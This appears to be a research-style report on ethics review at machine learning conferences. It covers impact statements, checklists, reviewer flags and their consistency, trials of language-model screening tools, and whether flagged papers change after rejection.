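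Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to mitigate the harms, and 2.2% described a mitigation that the authors had carried out. The program found no statement in two thirds of the accepted papers, so roughly 4% of accepted papers had a statement that included a mitigation. The proposals varied in quality. One group, whose method could expose patients' data, listed technical settings that would reduce the risk and said it planned to work with hospitals. Another wrote that someone should prevent its method from being used for anything with negative social effects.

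One of the 2021 statements proposed, as its safeguard, fine-tuning the trained agents on human preference data before deployment to bring them closer to human values. This is reasonable if the developer has good intentions, but a reviewer who checked only that the paper contained a mitigation would have no reason to ask whose preferences the developer would use.

### Recent checklists and ethics statements

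The largest recent study, Jinnath and Zhao's *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), analysed the published checklists of 3,214 language research papers from EMNLP 2025, the first conference to release them under the ACL policy. For 53% of the papers, the authors did not report discussing any potential risks. Authors were much more likely to report on their experiments and data.

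Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks of their work, which may be too strong. They examined 223 No answers to the risk question, justified or unjustified, among the 1,809 papers in the main track. That is far fewer than 53% of the track, so most of the others had presumably answered N/A. Some of those papers may have carried no risk worth discussing, but N/A has become the easiest way to avoid the question, much as the opt-out was in 2020.

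Authors who answered No to a question were supposed to explain why. Across the whole checklist, 45% of these explanations in the main track were missing or had ten words or fewer. The risk question had the highest rate of missing explanations, at 17%, compared with 3% for the question about disclosing the use of AI assistants.

Word count is again a rough measure, because a ten-word answer such as "This is a proof about grammars and has no users" would count as inadequate, while a long, evasive one would pass. The empty boxes and the contradictions are harder to excuse. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 6%), authors answered No to a general question and then Yes to a follow-up that made sense only after a Yes.

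Yes answers were not always reliable either. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited their limitations section as their discussion of risks, when it covered only technical shortcomings. They do not report how often this happened. The ACL organisers had hoped that publishing the checklists would make authors more careful, but the checklists from earlier years are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

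*PAC Reasoning* (2025) answered No to the broader impacts question in its NeurIPS checklist and explained only that the draft did not discuss them. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) answered N/A, explaining that the work was foundational and that the authors saw no clear pathway to harms or benefits "tied exclusively to our contributions". Hardly any method could meet that standard, since people almost always combine a method with others before it does harm. A posted version of *Tool-Genesis* (2026), which uses the ICML format, still has the template's instructions to authors in its impact section, including the ready-made sentence they could have copied. These examples do not show how common such answers are.

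*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of a smaller field, similarly found that few authors wrote ethics statements and that those who did often failed to engage with the consequences of their work. It partly attributes this to the NeurIPS format, and argues that a long checklist leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy and does not reach the paper's readers. It recommends allowing an extra page for ethics and including good examples in the call for papers.

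### Recognising misuse without mitigating it

Most machine learning papers have no obvious misuse, so low figures for the whole field are not necessarily alarming. Security research is a better test because attackers are part of its subject. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. The researchers first looked for an ethics section in each paper, then searched the rest for any relevant discussion.

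Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 51% of the papers. Authors mentioned possible misuse in 37%. None reported warning the makers of a vulnerable system before publishing, although such warnings are standard practice in cybersecurity. Some had less reason to give a warning because they had tested old models or small ones they had trained themselves, but Lent and colleagues point out that papers on current commercial models didn't mention one either.

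Authors who presented defences were the most likely to claim that their work carried no risk. Some described defences as unlikely or impossible to misuse, and a few presented them as morally noble. Another group, however, warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. If researchers who build protections tend to see them as harmless, alignment researchers might see their own work the same way, although Lent and colleagues did not study alignment papers.

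The 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Researchers build these agents to test security, but anyone who obtains one could use it on a system without the owner's permission. Happe and Cito scored what each paper reported on eleven points, including whether the authors recognised their work as dual-use and what they did about it.

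The authors recognised dual use in 57% of the papers, gave a concrete example or effect in 35%, and reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. A countermeasure counted as concrete if they had disclosed a vulnerability or a way around a model's safeguards, restricted access to their system for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general security advice raises the share to about a third.

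Authors acknowledged dual use in 31 papers, but 48% of these papers had no countermeasure of any kind and 77% had no concrete one. These authors were still much more likely than the others to offer at least general advice. They were also more likely to report a concrete countermeasure (23% against 4%), but with so few papers that difference could be chance.

In 91% of the papers, the authors described how they had stopped the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for example by running it on an isolated network. These precautions protect the laboratory but not people who are later attacked with the published system. The authors explicitly weighed benefits against harms and decided to go ahead in only 7% of the papers.

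The gap between recognition and mitigation partly reflects how Happe and Cito defined mitigation. Of the papers, 43% did not mention whether the code would be released, and some researchers may have withheld it for safety without saying so. On the most charitable reading, which counts every unreleased system as a deliberate precaution and also counts general advice, 70% of the papers had a countermeasure. But that reading assumes motives the researchers never stated, and a reviewer has to go by what is in the paper.

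### What a gatekeeper could learn from the statements

To judge a dual-use paper from its impact statement, a reviewer would want to know who might misuse the work, how they would get from the published method to the harm, and what would make this harder. The studies cover these points unevenly:

| Sample | Authors mentioned misuse | Authors offered a mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 231 NeurIPS 2021 statements (Liu and colleagues) | 14% mentioned malicious users | 11% proposed one; 2.2% carried one out |
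| 80 language security papers (Lent and colleagues) | 37% | No overall count; none reported warning a vendor before publication |
| 54 papers on attacking agents (Happe and Cito) | 57% recognised dual use | 15% reported a concrete one |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Liu and colleagues looked only at papers that had a statement and counted mitigations for any kind of harm, while the other two groups looked at whole papers in dangerous fields. Still, authors seem much more willing to mention misuse when the subject makes it hard to avoid, and concrete mitigations are uncommon in every row.

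The route from method to harm is the least studied of the three. Happe and Cito come closest to measuring it, finding that 35% of papers in their sample gave a concrete example or effect of dual use. Elsewhere, authors tended to name a harm such as deepfakes or surveillance without describing the steps that lead to it. Without those steps, a reviewer cannot tell whether the paper removes a serious or a trivial obstacle to misuse.

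If the 2021 figures hold for all 768 statements, a reviewer who searched them for mentions of malicious users would have found about 110 papers, few enough for a small team to read. But Liu and colleagues found that authors repeatedly named the same few harms, which ranged in severity from fake news to biochemical weapons. Most authors who mention deepfakes in a paper on image generation are naming a risk already obvious from the title.

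A statement that does not mention misuse is hard to interpret, because the work may be harmless, the authors may not have considered misuse, or they may have chosen not to mention it. Most statements do not mention misuse, so the omission is not a reason to suspect a paper. A reviewer who relied on the statements would spend a long time on the GPT-3 paper, whose authors wrote a statement of more than 4,000 words, and no time on a risky paper marked "Not applicable".

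Authors in these studies nearly always imagined the misuser as an outsider, but with alignment methods the misuser may be the developer itself, such as a censoring government. Boyarskaya and colleagues had found as early as 2020 that authors overlooked developers' intentions. Liu and colleagues recommended that authors also consider harm caused by well-intentioned people, but this would still leave out most censors.

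### Reflection as the aim

The impact statements may have had a purpose other than giving reviewers evidence, which is how the discussion so far has treated them. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that the requirement might have been meant to encourage researchers to examine their own values, to lead them to change their later research, or to make them less likely to be negligent or reckless. They take the distinction between negligence and recklessness from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who defines negligence as failing to foresee and mitigate an unreasonable risk, and recklessness as going ahead despite one. A short statement could have helped with any of these aims even if it never influenced a decision.

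Most authors, including most theorists, wrote something in their impact statements. In the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, authors raised a fairly wide range of consequences. By contrast, an earlier study of influential machine learning papers had found that authors almost never discussed benefits or harms to society. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said the requirement had made them think.

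The text of a statement is weak evidence of how much thought went into it, since an author can think hard for a week and write two sentences, or paste in two paragraphs without thinking. Nanayakkara and colleagues proposed interviewing researchers and following their later work to find out whether writing a statement had changed anything. The timing also worked against the 2020 requirement, because NeurIPS announced it when many projects were well advanced, and most authors seem to have written their statements at the end, when it was too late to choose a different project.

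Ashurst and colleagues argue that nobody could judge the full potential of impact statements from one year in which authors had little guidance. Authors interpreted the task in very different ways. Some considered only effects within the next six months, some considered only effects that were entirely new, and others wrote about whether their results were reproducible. This confusion would probably have lessened with time and clearer instructions.

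The defence is fair to the 2020 authors, but it is less persuasive as a prediction that statements would have kept improving. By 2025, ACL authors had years of guidance and knew their answers would be public, yet about half still did not report discussing risks. But they were filling in a 23-question checklist, which is a different exercise from writing a statement. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped them most. The 2020 proceedings supplied almost 1,900 examples, but NeurIPS dropped the requirement before the next year's authors could use them.

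## How papers are flagged and judged

Authors write little about misuse, so ethics review depends mainly on technical reviewers noticing the risk themselves while they check whether a paper is correct and new. Reviewers must then decide whether to flag the paper by ticking a box that they leave empty for nearly every paper.

### The reviewer's tick

The NeurIPS review form for 2026 has ten options for ethical concerns. One is for papers with no concerns or very minor ones. Eight name a type of major concern: human subjects, data privacy and consent, data quality, safety and security, discrimination, deception and harassment, the environment, and human rights, which includes surveillance. Ticking any of these eight sends the paper to ethics review. NeurIPS tells reviewers to flag a paper only if the concern, once confirmed, would justify rejection, and not to lower the paper's score in the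 meantime.

The tenth option is for a clear, major concern on which the reviewer needs no expert advice. The reviewer describes the problem in the review and alerts the area chair, and no ethics reviewer has to see the paper. The handbook's example of a missing dual-use discussion falls under this option. So a technical reviewer and an area chair can settle a dual-use problem between themselves, even if neither knows much about misuse.

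Ethical concerns also affect a paper's ordinary review score. NeurIPS reserves its two highest overall scores for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and lists unaddressed ones as a possible reason for the lowest score. A reviewer can therefore contribute to a paper's rejection on ethical grounds without flagging it, and that paper will not appear in counts of flagged papers.

NeurIPS asks ethics reviewers whether the flagged concern is valid, whether there are others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. The authors need not have eliminated the risk, and the ethics reviewer may conclude that there was no problem. In 2026 each ethics reviewer took up to five papers, and the main review period lasted two weeks in July.

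NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) explain how to judge a harmful application. If the application is incidental to the contribution, the authors should replace it, for instance (in the organisers' extreme example) by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. If the two are inseparable, as in a method for reconstructing a speaker's face from their voice, reviewers should ask whether the scientific merit outweighs the harm. Replacing the application makes a paper less objectionable, but anyone can restore the original, and the organisers still expect the authors to mention the possible misuse.

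According to the same guidelines, most papers present general-purpose methods, while ethical problems are easier to see in deployed applications. Harm also tends to come from the combined progress of many papers, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them.

### How many papers reviewers flag

Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions to the NeurIPS main track in 2021. NeurIPS (2023) reported totals of 474 flagged papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, which include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. The program chairs' retrospective on NeurIPS 2025 gives no count of ethics flags.

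| Conference | Papers flagged | Submissions | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 9,122 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022, both tracks | 474 | 10,858 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 502 | 13,321 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2022 | 107 | 3,422 | 3.1% |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 4,955 | 3.8% |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 143 | 1,797 | 8.0% |

The counts of flags are inexact. In their retrospective on 2022, the NeurIPS ethics review chairs reported 419 flags in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, but their successors reported 362 and 112 for the same year.

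The 2023 chairs were pleased that the overall rate had fallen, and especially that the datasets track's rate had dropped from 25% to 11%. They believed researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the main-track form had also changed. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming a concern, or tick "I don't know". In 2023 they had to name at least one area, which probably discouraged some careless flags. The datasets track also more than doubled in size, so its papers and reviewers may have differed from the year before.

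ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can count the flags. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues found 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Much of this increase comes from the growth of the conference, but reviewers also seem to be flagging a larger share of papers. They flagged 3.1% of submissions in 2022, based on the submission total in Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*. Across the 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 that Nishi and colleagues collected, the share was 5.2%, even though the 2021 data contain no flags. The counts alone cannot show whether the research has become more worrying or the reviewers more cautious or more careless.

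Only a minority of flags concern what people might do with the work. The closest category on the older NeurIPS forms was "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which reviewers ticked for 52 papers in 2021, 47 main-track papers in 2022 and 76 in 2023. The last figure is 0.6% of that year's main-track submissions. Discrimination and bias came first in 2023, with 122 of the 395 flagged main-track papers, or 31%. (The chairs reported 33.7%, apparently because they divided by the 2022 total.)

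### Two committees, mostly different flags

In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. The authors received both sets of reviews and, according to NeurIPS, had instructions to answer each separately. The experiment was mainly about acceptance, but Bengio and colleagues also used it to compare ethics flags:

| | Second committee flagged the paper | Second committee did not |
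|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged the paper | 3 | 20 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 |

One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If both had picked at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 of a paper (23 × 22 / 882), and an overlap of three or more would have occurred only about 2% of the time. The committees were therefore probably responding to something real in the papers. Still, each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that the other flagged.

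Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they do no better than chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of papers on which the committees agreed, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each one flagged. They agreed on 843 papers, or 95.58%, but 840 of those were papers that neither committee flagged. By chance, they would have agreed on 95.03%. Kappa is therefore 0.0055 / 0.0497, or about 0.11.

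This figure depends on three papers that both committees flagged. With two such papers, kappa would have been 0.07, and with five it would have been 0.20. Kappa also tends to be low when judges are looking for something rare. Some flags were mistakes, which could have moved the figure in either direction. Reviewers who flag papers out of dislike will often pick different ones, which lowers kappa. But two committees could easily flag the same paper for plagiarism, which was outside the scope of ethics review, and that raises kappa.

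The most important measure of a filter is the share of worrying papers it catches, and the experiment gives only a rough idea of that share. If half of each committee's flags were mistakes that the other did not repeat, each would have made about 11 correct flags, three of them shared. Each would then have caught about a quarter of the papers that the other had correctly flagged. The true catch rate could be even lower, because this calculation leaves out problems too obscure for either committee to notice.

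In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one of their reviewers, and just eight papers had flags from more than one. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the duplicate test, since a reviewer who has seen a colleague's flag has little reason to add another. But when Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 flagged ICLR papers, they also found that in most cases only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it 4 or 5, so a reviewer can object on ethical grounds without having a low opinion of the work.

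### Mistaken flags

Many flags have nothing to do with harm. In 2021 some NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers for poorly presented results. Others flagged suspected plagiarism, which should have gone to the program chairs. The organisers were partly to blame because they had listed plagiarism on the form as an example of an ethical issue.

In 2022 the ethics review chairs found 115 flagged main-track papers with no area of concern marked. The form had no space for a reason either, so the chairs had to check all 115 by hand. They found no apparent issue in 103, about a quarter of all the main-track flags they counted that year. In the datasets track, they found no apparent issue in 50 of the 81 flagged papers. They confirmed ethical issues in the other 31, and rated 25 serious and four severe.

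Natural language processing conferences have had similar trouble. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs counted 391 flagged papers and thought 75 of them needed a full ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that reviewers left the justification blank for "a huge majority" of flagged papers or filled it with phrases such as "No ethical concerns". Reviewers also flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, which is optional, or only because they involved human annotators or a sensitive subject.

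Alikhani and Prabhakaran want ethics review reserved for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This is a practical way to limit the workload, and it avoids punishing one author for what everyone in the field does. But it is poorly suited to finding dual-use problems in ordinary techniques, because a new version of a widely used technique is less likely to fall outside the norms.

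### Missed papers

Flagging a paper by mistake wastes some of an expert's time, but a missed paper gets no ethics review, and organisers usually can't tell that it was missed.

Late in the 2021 process, the NeurIPS program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. The ethics review chairs did a similar search in 2022, using terms such as "facial recognition". Neither year's retrospective gives the number of papers found this way.

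A keyword search works well for a withdrawn dataset, because authors who use it normally name it. It works adequately for facial recognition. When the harm depends on who later adopts a general method, there may be no distinctive word to search for. The chairs also chose terms associated with problems in earlier years, so the searches could find more papers with familiar problems but were unlikely to uncover new ones.

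### When ethics reviewers disagree

NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers for 2021, many from outside machine learning, and aimed to assign two to each flagged paper. In the end, 202 papers received two ethics reviews and 48 received one.

Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found an ethical issue in 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. At least one reviewer saw no issue in 61% of these papers, and in 58% of those cases the other reviewer agreed.

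The same kappa calculation, treating the two ethics reviewers as interchangeable, gives about 0.49, much higher than the 0.11 for flagging. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the ethics reviewers judged a small set of papers in which problems were common. Each pair could also discuss the paper together, so their answers may not have been independent. Still, reviewers with relevant expertise seem to agree reasonably often when asked directly about a paper's ethics. Most of the inconsistency arises earlier, when technical reviewers decide which papers the experts will see.

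Ethics reviewers found it harder to agree on whether authors had dealt with an issue properly. In 82% of papers with two reviews, at least one reviewer thought the authors had not acknowledged the problem. In 43% of those cases, the other reviewer thought they had acknowledged it adequately, so the reviewers split on about 35% of the papers. For dual-use papers, this disagreement matters more than the one about whether an issue exists, because the usual remedy for a dual-use concern is to discuss it better.

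Some of the disagreement may have come from a shortage of the right expertise. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had a background in discrimination and fairness but only 13 knew about legal compliance, though reviewers raised the two concerns about similar numbers of papers (34 and 28, respectively). Ethics reviewers did not have to read the papers in full, but many found that the checklist's pointers to relevant passages were not enough to judge whether the authors had thought about harm.

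### From advice to decision

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can only advise, and authors may reply to them. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The 2023 guidelines had given area chairs the power to reject papers for gross violations. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes the main program committee as the "sole decision-making process" for acceptance. There is a reasonable case for this division, since an ethics reviewer may be judging a paper in an unfamiliar field. But an ethics reviewer who is sure that a paper is dangerous must convince someone whose main job is to select good research.

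ICLR gave its program chairs even more control over which papers the experts saw. According to ICLR's account of the process, five chairs went through all 190 flagged papers in 2023 and decided which to send to the ethics committee. They did not send papers about models with potential ethical biases, such as large language models, unless there was some deployment or immediate harm. At least 20 papers received a detailed ethics review. The organisers gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and promised to review lower-scoring ones if they came up for acceptance. Under those rules, the chairs could easily have held back a paper on a new training method with no product attached.

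Few of these reviews ended in a rejection on ethical grounds:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given ethics review | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Not reported | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 250 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 | 113 | 7, of which 6 later accepted | Unclear |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 | 5 | None reported |

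The 2020 NeurIPS figures stand out because that year's 22 ethics reviewers saw only papers with strong technical reviews, so an ethical objection could still change the result. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes the chairs as saying they rejected the four papers after a thorough assessment involving the original reviewers and every level of chair. They accepted seven others conditionally, asking some authors to rewrite the impact statement and others to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

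Lance Fortnow, who wrote the Computational Complexity post, could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. He thought they might have had legitimate reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but warned of "a fine line" between rejecting papers for such reasons and rejecting them for asking unwelcome questions. The worry is fair, particularly because NeurIPS had not published the guidelines it gave to ethics reviewers that year.

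In 2021 the main track rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, although about twenty times as many papers were flagged as the year before. The lower rejection rate is more likely due to experts now reviewing every flagged paper, including many that would have been rejected anyway, than to authors becoming so much more careful within a year. The datasets track, which joined the ethics process late, had ten flagged papers, and its chairs rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

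In 2021 the chairs accepted 16% of flagged papers, or about 42, and attached ethical conditions to eight of them. They accepted 25.6% of all submissions. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. These differences do not show that ethics flags hurt a paper's chances, because reviewers sometimes flagged work they already disliked.

The conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) shows most clearly how advice becomes a decision, because both sets of chairs published accounts. In NAACL's report on the process, the ethics chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged 156 papers across three tracks. Removing mistaken flags left 113 to review. The ethics chairs made recommendations for the 30 that were not already likely to be rejected: accept 11, accept 15 with conditions, and reject four on ethical grounds.

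*Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, by program chairs Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), lists 13 recommendations for conditional acceptance and four for rejection. The program chairs conditionally accepted seven papers and later rejected one of them. Some of the other papers failed on technical grounds, so the figures do not show how often the program chairs overruled the ethics chairs.

In a sample letter to authors, the NAACL program committee asked for a fuller discussion of what would happen if people deployed the technology: how it might fail, whom the failures would hurt, and what malicious uses regulators should know about. Authors could meet this condition by adding text to the paper. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues thought this would fix most papers whose implications had received too little thought, but that for some "one would need to re-think the research!" It was too late to ask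 authors to do that just before publication.

The program chairs wanted universities' institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects before it starts, to take over much of the ethics review. These boards can spend weeks or months on one study. The ethics chairs replied that the boards decide whether research should be carried out, whereas a conference decides whether it should be published. The program chairs considered these essentially the same question. The boards would be well suited to a dispute about annotators' pay, but a paper that presents only an algorithm may involve no human subjects and so may never come before a board.

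### Education as a reason for leniency

Conference organisers do not see the low number of rejections as a failure. The 2022 NeurIPS ethics chairs wanted to set norms about harm and dual use "rather than to impose penalties" on researchers who do technically important work. The 2023 guidelines express the hope that ethics will "guide, not limit" science. NAACL's ethics chairs thought that catching every paper somebody might call unethical was impossible, or at least very impractical, and that a punitive process was counterproductive. Participants in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study about security and privacy conferences, thought rejection should generally be a last resort.

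This approach suits most of the problems that ethics reviewers find. Authors who forgot to report what they paid their annotators can add the figure, and those who used a withdrawn dataset may be able to switch to another. Bengio and colleagues report that some authors made significant improvements after ethics review, although authors responded to only 31% of the 452 reviews.

Education is less useful against the rare paper that gives people a dangerous new ability. A better discussion of the danger would not take the ability away, and might advertise it. Rejection is also limited, because authors can submit the paper to another conference whose reviewers may never learn of the flag.

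### The number of ethics reviewers

NeurIPS invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers for its main track in 2022 and recruited 128. In 2023 it recruited 396. If reviewers had flagged the 21,575 main-track submissions of 2025 at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2%, about 690 papers would have gone to ethics review. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, NeurIPS would have needed about 276 volunteers, fewer than it recruited in 2023.

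ICML has far fewer ethics reviewers than NeurIPS. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and had 17,886 reviewers but only 56 ethics reviewers. At the same flag rate as NeurIPS, each ethics reviewer would have had 14 papers if each flagged paper got one review, or 28 if it got two. ICML would have to flag fewer papers than NeurIPS or triage them more strictly.

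Growth also affects the people who flag papers. The NeurIPS program chairs recruited more first-time area chairs in 2025 and noticed reviewers raising scores just to end discussions with authors. Reviewers who are that tired of arguing seem unlikely to raise ethical concerns.

### Could software do the screening?

After the disappointing results of 2021, Bengio and colleagues recommended automatic flagging early in the review process. Some checks are easy to automate because a program can compare one document with another. In 2024, for example, ICLR used scripts in an investigation that found plagiarism and papers under review at two conferences at once. A paper's potential for harm is harder to check automatically because it depends on what might happen in the future.

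In 2024, NeurIPS tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that checked authors' answers to the paper checklist before they submitted their papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built the tool and describe it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). For each question, the model received the answer, the justification, the official guidance and the paper, and returned written comments with a score. Only the submitting authors saw the results. They made 234 submissions to the tool, including some repeats.

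About 70% of the authors who completed surveys both before and after using the tool found it useful. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The tool marked at least eight of the 15 answers as needing improvement for every author, and 12 or more for over half of them. Flagging everyone may be tolerable in a tool that gives advice, but it makes the tool useless for screening papers.

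The tool's worst result for use as a filter was on the ethics question. Goldberg and colleagues ran the tool several times on the same papers. On 14 of the 15 questions, scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between papers. The exception was whether the research conformed to the NeurIPS code of ethics, where running the tool again changed the score about as much as switching to another paper. The model also went off topic, raising reproducibility as an ethics problem.

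Authors could also game the tool. Goldberg and colleagues had a second model rewrite the justifications, with three attempts per paper, without changing the paper itself. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The tool gave full marks to rewritten answers that contained an invented description of hardware and a made-up web address for code that did not exist.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model would probably make fewer of the factual errors that authors complained about. The gaming problem may last longer, because authors can use better models too. An organiser could reduce it by having the model judge the paper and ignore the authors' justifications.

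In the same period, *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) tested four open models on the easier task of listing the concerns in passages from published ethics statements. The models were mostly right, but they tended to add concerns that the human annotators had not found. They also missed negations, so a statement that a paper raised no ethical concerns could be counted as a concern. A tool that reads only ethics statements can find only the risks that authors chose to mention.

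More recent work shows that screening on this scale is affordable. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 abstracts by main subject and kept 8,374 (12.1%) as being about ethics or safety. The researchers told the model to keep a paper when in doubt, because a second, more detailed prompt would later remove any that didn't belong. Screening first cost about 81% less than running the detailed prompt on every paper. A conference could copy this two-stage design but would need a different sorting rule, because selecting papers about safety could flag harmless work and miss dangerous papers that don't mention safety.

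*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested how well language models judge the quality, not the ethics, of ICLR submissions. After recalibration, the best approach reached a kappa of 0.112. Judged against reviewers' scores at the real acceptance rate, none of the approaches was more accurate than rejecting every paper. This may be partly because human judgments of quality are inconsistent. The researchers warned against letting any of these systems accept or reject papers on its own.

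None of these experiments measured how well a model finds papers that ethics reviewers would consider harmful. That test would need reliably labelled papers. ICLR's public reviews include almost 2,500 flagged papers, but if its flags are as inconsistent as those at NeurIPS in 2021, a model trained to predict them would mostly learn which reviewers happened to tick the box. Ethics reviewers' verdicts would be a better standard, although outsiders would see only some of them because NeurIPS lets accepted papers' authors decide whether to make the verdicts public.

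Even an accurate screen would produce many false alarms, because seriously harmful papers are rare. Suppose that one ICML submission in 200 deserved close ethical scrutiny, and that a model caught 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Of the 24,661 submissions in 2026, it would flag about 111 correctly and 1,227 by mistake. The 56 ethics reviewers would have about 24 papers each, and about two of those would deserve close scrutiny. This might still improve on human flagging if committees catch only a quarter of the papers they should, but ICML would need more ethics reviewers or a second stage of screening.

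Language models may already influence some ethics flags unofficially. In 2026, ICML split its main-track reviewers between two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. In an anonymous survey Kim and colleagues ran afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use.

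## What happens to flagged papers after the decision

Conferences reject most flagged papers, nearly always on technical grounds. The authors then submit their papers elsewhere, post them online or abandon them, and the reviewers who objected have no further say. ICLR's public records are the best source on what happens next, since NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

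### Tracing the flagged papers

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues used the ICLR records to find out whether authors change their research after an ethics flag. They searched 185,194 public reviews for flags and found them on 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

To find later versions of each paper, the researchers searched OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, using variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive words from the abstract. Matching titles alone would have missed many versions, because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors. The researchers ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity and kept the 601 best matches. After reading each pair of papers, they judged that 446 were later versions of the same project.

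For each of the 446, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and recorded what had changed:

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

A change was mainly rhetorical if the authors rewrote their limitations, claims or discussion of harm but did not change the technical work. Procedures included consent, data access and release, while methods included data, models and experiments. In 83% of cases, the authors either did not address the concern or only changed how they wrote about it. In the other 76 cases, they made changes such as removing people's identifiers from data, adding safety evaluations or getting approval from an institutional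 review board.

### Concessions that authors later dropped

To find out why so few authors changed their research, Nishi and colleagues looked at the 25 review histories they had read in full. They had chosen these for variety. In 11 the research seemed to have changed, in six the relevant practice already existed before the flag, and in eight there was no apparent change. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length in their rebuttal (the written response to reviewers) and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the later version of the paper. The researchers do not say in how many of the 25 cases this happened. Several authors treated the objection as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline.

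Their explanation is that reviewers have influence only while they can still raise a paper's score. Authors certainly have a reason to be agreeable during that time. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, cites an analysis of ICLR in 2024 and 2025 in which about 56–58% of papers whose scores rose after the rebuttal got in, compared with 8–12% of those whose scores stayed the same. (Better papers are also easier to defend, so the rebuttals do not explain the whole gap.)

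The same survey cites an audit of promises at ICLR 2025. Authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal and had not fulfilled about a quarter of them in the final version, which exists only for accepted papers. Missing experiments were among the most common broken promises. Authors thus sometimes drop promises even after acceptance, and it is unclear whether they drop ethical ones more readily.

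The explanation fits 2026 less well. That year someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. In response, ICLR (2026) reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs. A concession could still impress the new area chair, who read the discussion, but it could no longer raise the reviewer's score. About 44% of the flags in the study come from that year.

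Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One said the later version of their paper was "mostly similar", with more tables and metrics, and thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

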